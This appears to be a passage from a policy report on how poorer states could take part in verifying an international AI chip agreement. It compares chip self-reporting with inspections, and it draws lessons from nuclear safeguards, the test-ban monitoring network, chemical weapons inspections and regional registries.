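Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries that restricting access to AI models would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies. He proposes attestation by chips, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that models can circulate widely with some supervision. His paper is a personal argument, not Brazilian policy. This report does not establish the official positions of governments in the Gulf, India and Africa on tracking or remote disabling, so a negotiator should ask them before assuming they would accept or refuse.

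### Compared with inspectors or exclusion

A state that rejects chip reporting may still be monitored. Aarne and Petrie expect that governments that see AI as comparable to nuclear technology will seek some form of oversight. Reason (2025), citing Reuters, reports that US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted. The practice covers only selected shipments under investigation, and its extent is unknown. By contrast, an importer that agrees to a reporting system knows about it and can negotiate who receives the data.

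Inspection is the other main alternative, and it can be much more intrusive. An inspector walking through a data centre sees equipment, staff and security arrangements that have nothing to do with AI rules. Announced visits are easier to accept but less useful. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Inspectors would have to come at short notice to be effective.

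At a site with 2,000 chips, quarterly counts by hand would keep foreign inspectors inside for about 1,330 hours a year. If the chips reported their own status, inspectors could check a sample of 300 once a year, which would take 50 hours. A suspicious government might well prefer self-reporting chips to the longer inspections.

That comparison holds only if the treaty lets chip reports replace some inspections. Tamper-evident chips still need inspections, and nervous members will be tempted to keep the old number of visits and add the reports. A low-capacity state should therefore ask for a written commitment to fewer routine inspections once its chips have reported reliably for, say, a year.

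Exclusion from the agreement may be worse than either. Under the 2025 draft agreement, members would generally not sell AI chips to outsiders, so a country that refused reporting on principle might keep full control over its data centre but be unable to get enough chips to fill it. For such a country, chip reporting is probably the less intrusive choice, at least if nobody can use it to switch the chips off.

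### Consent without the means to check

A low-capacity state that joins the agreement will have to rely on others to tell it what the chips do. Its consent can still be meaningful, since governments regularly approve aircraft and medicines that they could not test themselves. But in those cases they can choose which experts to consult and can withdraw their approval later.

Even good experts may miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that engineers from countries that distrust each other justify every choice as they design the device, because a hidden flaw is harder to find afterwards. A small state could then rely on American and Chinese engineers to look for each other's backdoors.

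This protection works only if the two powers don't collude, and running an agreement together gives them a common interest in watching everyone else. A small state would need a reviewer that neither power controls, such as a team appointed by several importing countries or a regional verifier.

The state should also know every function that collects data or restricts the chip, and who can use it. In 2025 NVIDIA defended monitoring software that works "with the user's knowledge and consent", and contrasted kill switches with optional features that users control. It has since announced that many foreign cloud companies must use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Those customers will know about the software, but can refuse it only by giving up the chips. A poor country that signs a treaty to avoid losing access to AI chips would face much the same choice.

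Approval of one firmware version doesn't cover the next. The treaty could require 30 days' notice of each update and a description of the changes, which reviewers chosen by the state could check. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, but reviewers should examine those most closely afterwards, because a new function is easier to hide in a rushed update.

Withdrawal is the hardest part to arrange. A state whose chips only report on their use can stop the reports and face the political consequences. But a state whose chips need licences to run could see its data centres shut down within weeks of withdrawing, even if the treaty allows it to leave. Before signing, a government should find out what its chips could still do after the last licence expired.

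## Shared verification bodies and the record of earlier treaties

A state that cannot afford its own registrars, engineers and inspectors might share them with other states. Treaties on nuclear material, nuclear tests and chemical weapons each give part of the checking to a central body, and all three bodies are more than 25 years old. Their record shows which work a central body can take over and which stays with national officials.

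### What nuclear safeguards ask of a small state

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency does much of this work itself. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Each state must still keep its own system to account for and control nuclear material, which is the nuclear counterpart of a chip registry.

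That duty applies even to countries that have never planned a reactor. Hospitals and factories use depleted uranium, for instance as shielding, so nearly every country probably has some nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) lists what such a country needs: adequate laws, a way to license users, an authority independent of those users, a contact point for the agency, and procedures for admitting inspectors. The country must also report its imports and exports of uranium and thorium at least once a year.

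The IAEA expects that a state with little nuclear material might have only two people mainly responsible for safeguards, and that both might have other duties. It advises having at least two so that the work continues when one is away. Almost any government could find two officials, though they may need help to learn the job. The agency's COMPASS programme, which helps states build national accounting systems and the authorities that run them, completed its first regular cycle only recently, more than half a century after the NPT took effect.

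### Small quantities protocols

Two officials can manage partly because the IAEA asks less of states that have little nuclear material. In 1974 it standardised the small quantities protocol, which is added to a safeguards agreement and suspends most of its detailed procedures. To qualify, a state could have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor or fuel plant. It could hold no more than 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (with lower enrichment counting for less), 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each of depleted uranium and thorium.

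The original protocol suspended both the state's first report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the IAEA could not check whether a state qualified for the exemption. In June 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors accepted that the protocols were a weakness in the safeguards system. The Board tightened them that September, when 76 states had one in force, according to the IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*. States with an existing or planned facility could no longer have a protocol.

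The table sets the two versions beside a rule that an AI agreement might adopt.

| Duty | Original protocol (1974) | Revised protocol (2005) | Possible rule for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep national accounts | Required | Required | Keep a chip registry, alone or with other states |
| Report all holdings on joining | Suspended | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the protocol takes effect | List every AI chip on joining |
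| Admit inspectors | Suspended | Ad hoc and special inspections | Spot checks and challenge inspections |
| Announce a new facility | At least 180 days before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build | When a buyer orders the chips |
| Report imports and exports | At least once a year | At least once a year | With each shipment, through the exporter |

The Board revised the text within months, but each state then had to accept the change in an exchange of letters. Fifteen years later, the IAEA (2020) announced that its head had written to 31 countries that still had the old version. By 30 June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). These 99 states are just over half of the 191 with safeguards agreements in force, so a lighter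 set of duties is the usual form of membership.

States that keep the original protocol can miss out on the IAEA's yearly conclusion about whether their nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA reported that it drew this conclusion for 175 of 190 states for 2024, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. The agency lacked the evidence to clear those 15, but it had not found that they cheated. In June 2026 the EU (2026) was still urging the remaining states to update or give up their protocols. An AI agreement that allowed chip sales only to states with a clean finding would punish this kind of delay far more heavily.

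An exemption can also outlast the reason for it. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* notes that around 2021 Saudi Arabia had still not accepted the revised protocol, although it had said it wanted nuclear energy. Saudi Arabia's original protocol ended only in the year to June 2025. An exemption for chips would be safer if it lapsed automatically once a state's holdings passed a limit.

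That limit would be hard to set. A country would need about 32 H100s, or four standard servers, to reach the 2025 draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations within a year. A limit at that level would relieve many ministries and universities with one or two machines, but not a country with a 2,000-chip data centre. Members would have to define the limit by computing power instead of number of chips, because newer chips are faster. They would also have to lower it as developers learned to do more with less computation.

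A fixed limit suits nuclear material better than chips, because a kilogram of plutonium stays a kilogram, while 32 chips can perform another 10²⁴ operations every year. Nuclear programmes also usually give more warning. The IAEA estimates how long each route to nuclear weapons material would take a state, counts two years or less as "near term", and puts most of its effort into the short routes. A forbidden training run takes less than two weeks on a thousand H100s, so a verifier would have to treat almost every route to such a run as short and learn about new chips before they arrived.

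### Accounting with the neighbours

Some states share their nuclear accounting. In the European Union, the European Commission is primarily responsible for safeguards under the Euratom Treaty. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC. In both cases, the IAEA carries out its own checks in addition to the regional ones, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

Euratom is the better model for saving administrative work, but it relies on the unusual power of European law to bind nuclear operators directly, and those operators report to the Commission. An African Union official could not demand a list of chips from a company in Kampala unless Uganda had passed a law allowing it. ABACC is more useful as a model of trust. As rivals, Argentina and Brazil each had a reason to look closely at the other's plants. Both already had their own nuclear engineers when ABACC began.

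Low-capacity states have much less experience with this kind of sharing. When the IAEA published its guide in 2013, no state with a small quantities protocol had a regional authority involved in its safeguards, so the states with the fewest officials were each doing the work alone. A regional body might still work for them, but Europe's success with well-staffed governments is only weak evidence that it would.

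### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is the closest precedent for moving monitoring from states to instruments. Its stations detect explosions in the ground, oceans and atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive traces. They send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses the data and gives all members access to the data and the results.

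The treaty is not yet in force, but the network already operates provisionally. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). Its budgets have totalled about $3.1 billion, about 80 percent of it for verification. This money funds a service for 187 signatory states, most of which could not have built anything similar.

Seismic waves cross borders, so the test-ban network can detect an explosion in a country that has no sensors or seismologists and does not want to cooperate. Hidden AI chips give off no such signal, so the network is a good model for processing reports from known chips but offers little guidance on finding hidden ones.

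Central processing has not made national expertise unnecessary either. The data centre supplies analysis, but members judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. To do that, a government needs a national data centre, or at least a few people who can read the material from Vienna. In 2022, 26 years after the treaty opened for signature, the organisation launched a programme called National Data Centres for All. CTBTO describes its main parts:

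- secure accounts through which governments can reach the data
- help with designating a national data centre
- training for the people who will use it
- computer equipment for least developed, landlocked developing and small island states

The programme aims to enable every signatory to access and analyse the data, and CTBTO (2026) still called it a key part of its training work in 2025. The organisation frequently teaches in the participants' own languages. It would have little need for such a programme if all the poorer members had already been using the data. Access seems to have come well before the ability to use it, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many governments can examine a suspicious event.

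An AI agreement could require less of its members by letting the central body decide when a reading is suspicious. The 2025 draft does this in part, since its technical body evaluates the evidence alongside the United States and China. A state without analysts could then take part fully in the monitoring, but it would have to accept judgments it could not check.

A network of instruments also still depends on host governments. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports Israel's complaint that some stations in the Middle East remain unfinished and that others supply no data. Israel has not ratified the treaty and was criticising its neighbours, so it is not a neutral source. But any station needs a site, electricity and the host's permission, as would a landmark server.

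### Chemical inspectors and national laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It has a central inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends its own experts to chemical plants. A country with no chemists in its civil service can therefore rely on the OPCW to inspect a plant competently. The convention also sorts chemicals into schedules by risk and provides for challenge inspections. Ansari regards it as a useful precedent for AI governance.

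The country must still designate a national authority and pass laws that make the convention's bans binding on people and companies. Nearly every member has named an authority, but this overstates their progress, because a government can name an office without giving it staff or a budget. Members have been slower to pass the laws. More than twenty years after the convention took effect, a sizeable minority still lacked laws covering everything it requires, although the OPCW had offered them model laws and legal advice.

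The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had a similar problem to the chemical weapons treaty. In mid-2025, 55 years after the NPT took effect, three members had yet to bring into force the safeguards agreement it requires. Guinea and Somalia did so in 2026, according to the EU. These countries probably had very little to declare, and the obstacle was presumably a lack of attention from ministries and parliaments rather than a shortage of nuclear experts.

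A shared body could draft a model AI chip law, train judges and supply expert witnesses, but each state would have to pass the law itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention in effect lets states join first and legislate later, which is tolerable when a country has hardly any chemical industry. An AI agreement could allow the same for countries with almost no chips, provided the law was in force before the first large delivery. Governments that wanted a data centre would then have a strong reason to pass the law.

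### Gomes's blueprint

Gomes, the Brazilian government adviser, has the most developed plan for giving poorer countries a part in chip verification. He worries that these countries could end up with verification equipment they can use but not govern. His 2026 blueprint has four parts: funded pilot programmes, regional attestation authorities, consortia of experts, and national institutions able to evaluate AI systems. He also proposes a worldwide oversight body similar to the IAEA. The blueprint has no budget or staffing plan, so the entries on cost and staff below are rough judgments.

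| Proposal | Cost | Scarce staff | Risk to neutrality | Difficulty peculiar to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded pilots | About $2 million for 64 H100s, plus running costs | Local technicians | A donor may favour its own country's suppliers | The hardware is outdated within years |
| Regional authority | Moderate, shared by many states | Analysts and inspectors | Members may be lenient with each other | Smugglers can move chips to another region in days |
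| Expert consortium | Low to moderate | Registrars and security engineers | Large fee-payers may gain influence | Chips work without a registry entry |
| National evaluators | High for each state | AI specialists | Officials may have to judge their own government's projects | Models change faster than teams can test them |
| Worldwide body | Highest in total, low per state | Possibly hundreds of analysts | The great powers may dominate it | Late detection cannot undo a finished model |

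Development banks, bilateral agreements or special funds would pay for the pilots, which would put verifiable chips into public services such as hospitals, schools and advice for farmers. This is a sensible start because the country gets something useful in return for being monitored. A pilot in a hospital with power cuts would also show how often compliant chips fail their checks, which nobody has measured.

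The difficulty begins when the grant ends and the government has to pay the technicians. Gomes cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that a treaty can work while old equipment remains in use. The protocol is an equally good precedent for paying recurring costs, because its richer members contribute to a fund that has helped developing countries run their national ozone offices as well as replace equipment. An AI agreement could likewise pay for two or three officials in each low-capacity state, for a tiny fraction of the price of a data centre.

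### Sharing a regional office

The regional authorities would belong to existing organisations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. They would conduct attestation, handle disputes and adapt the standards to local rules.

Suppose ten states each have one site with 2,000 chips. Under the earlier assumptions about false alerts, each state would have about 150 hours of enquiries a year that the verifier cannot settle from abroad. The total is about 1,500 hours, or roughly one full-time job. A regional expert could do most of this work, although somebody local would sometimes have to visit the site.

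Sharing saves more on duties that need a minimum staff however few chips a state has. The 2025 draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern. An office closed from Friday evening to Monday morning could miss that deadline. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or five to six people working 1,600 hours each. Ten national desks would need about 55 people, but a shared desk would need five or six. Each state could then keep one official on call with the authority to act.

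A regional authority might be easier for its members to accept than a verifier from outside the region, but it would not necessarily be stricter or fairer. Its members might all want to attract data centres, and none would want a finding that scared investors away. Malaysia and Singapore, both ASEAN members, feature in investigations of chip smuggling, so an ASEAN authority might have to investigate governments that helped to appoint its staff. Pairing inspectors from rival states, as Argentina and Brazil do, would help. So would letting the worldwide body recheck a random sample of sites, much as the IAEA still inspects countries with regional safeguards.

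### Consortia and internet registries

Gomes models the consortia on the regional internet registries, the five non-profit organisations that each distribute blocks of internet addresses in their own part of the world. A consortium would pool experts and infrastructure so that smaller countries did not have to build their own full verification system. It could keep the chip registry, store copies of the chipmakers' certificates and employ the few engineers who can interpret an odd reading.

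The comparison fits the record-keeping well, but the incentives differ. A network operator wants its addresses in the registry because other networks may otherwise refuse its traffic. The owner of an AI chip has no such reason to register it, since the chip runs equally well without an entry. Expiring licences would give owners a reason if the consortium renewed them only for registered chips, but failures at the consortium could then stop a hospital's computers.

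Shared bodies can fail. AFRINIC, the internet registry for Africa, spent years in litigation with one of its members, and a court in Mauritius placed it in receivership in 2023. Internet addresses already in use kept working throughout, but chips that needed a new licence every 90 days might have stopped. A chip consortium would therefore need financial reserves, a second organisation ready to take over, and licences long enough to outlast a dispute.

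The national institutions in the blueprint would audit attestation logs, check that AI models operate within approved limits, and run red-team evaluations, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Gomes wants these institutions so that poorer countries do not depend entirely on outside judgment. They are a reasonable long-term goal, but requiring them for membership would make it harder for low-capacity states to join, because few could recruit and keep the specialists needed. One team per region would be more realistic at first.

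### A worldwide body and its workload

The worldwide body in the proposal would rely on automatic logs from the chips and on scheduled reviews. It would look more closely when computing patterns did not match the declared work, an outsider made a credible report, a training run passed an agreed threshold, or a scheduled attestation failed to arrive. If it found a problem, the state would first have to correct it under closer monitoring, and would lose its certification only if the problem continued. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body.

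The number of alerts could make this body large. If the verifier checks each of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips daily and 0.1 percent of the checks give a false alert, then

20,200,000 × 0.001 = 20,200 false alerts a day

If each alert took five minutes of human time, with software assistance, the work would come to about 614,000 hours a year, or some 380 full-time analysts, which is more than the whole staff of the CTBTO. The five minutes is a guess, and grouping alerts by site would cut the workload sharply. Most of the alerts would also come from outside the poorer countries. If about 18 percent of the chips are outside the United States and China, in line with the rest of the world's share of computing power, alerts from those chips would occupy about 70 analysts. A central service for low-capacity states alone would need even fewer, so staffing is unlikely to prevent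 it.

Ansari suggests another model that needs no worldwide body at first. It would begin with domestic rules coordinated as in the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and review each other's performance. Bilateral enforcement would follow, and then a treaty with inspections like the IAEA's. Governments could start soon because this approach uses existing tools. However, it would do the least for low-capacity states, because peer reviewers identify what an administration lacks but don't do the missing work.

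### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Ansari finds similarities between AI chips and nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, can be counted, and come from a few suppliers. Power monitoring serves a similar purpose to the environmental samples that inspectors take to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

AI chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. A detector at a port can pick out some nuclear cargo, but a customs officer has to open the box and recognise an AI server. A shared body could train that officer or send photographs of suspicious equipment to an expert abroad, but it could not be present at every crossing.

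The result of a violation is also harder to contain with AI than with nuclear material. If plutonium goes missing, somebody may still be able to recover it. After a forbidden training run, the model is a file that its makers can copy to other countries within hours, and sealing the chips will not remove those copies. A regional authority that met every three months to consider alerts would therefore suit nuclear accounting much better than AI. For AI, the authority's staff would need standing permission to send an inspector the same week, without waiting for member governments to agree.

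The nuclear regime took decades to build such institutions, so Ansari recommends that governments begin coordinating on chip registry standards now, before the more ambitious hardware is ready. A shared registry would be a good first task for a regional consortium because it can start with serial numbers and import records and needs no new chips. It would also show early which member governments can make chip owners on their territory declare their chips.
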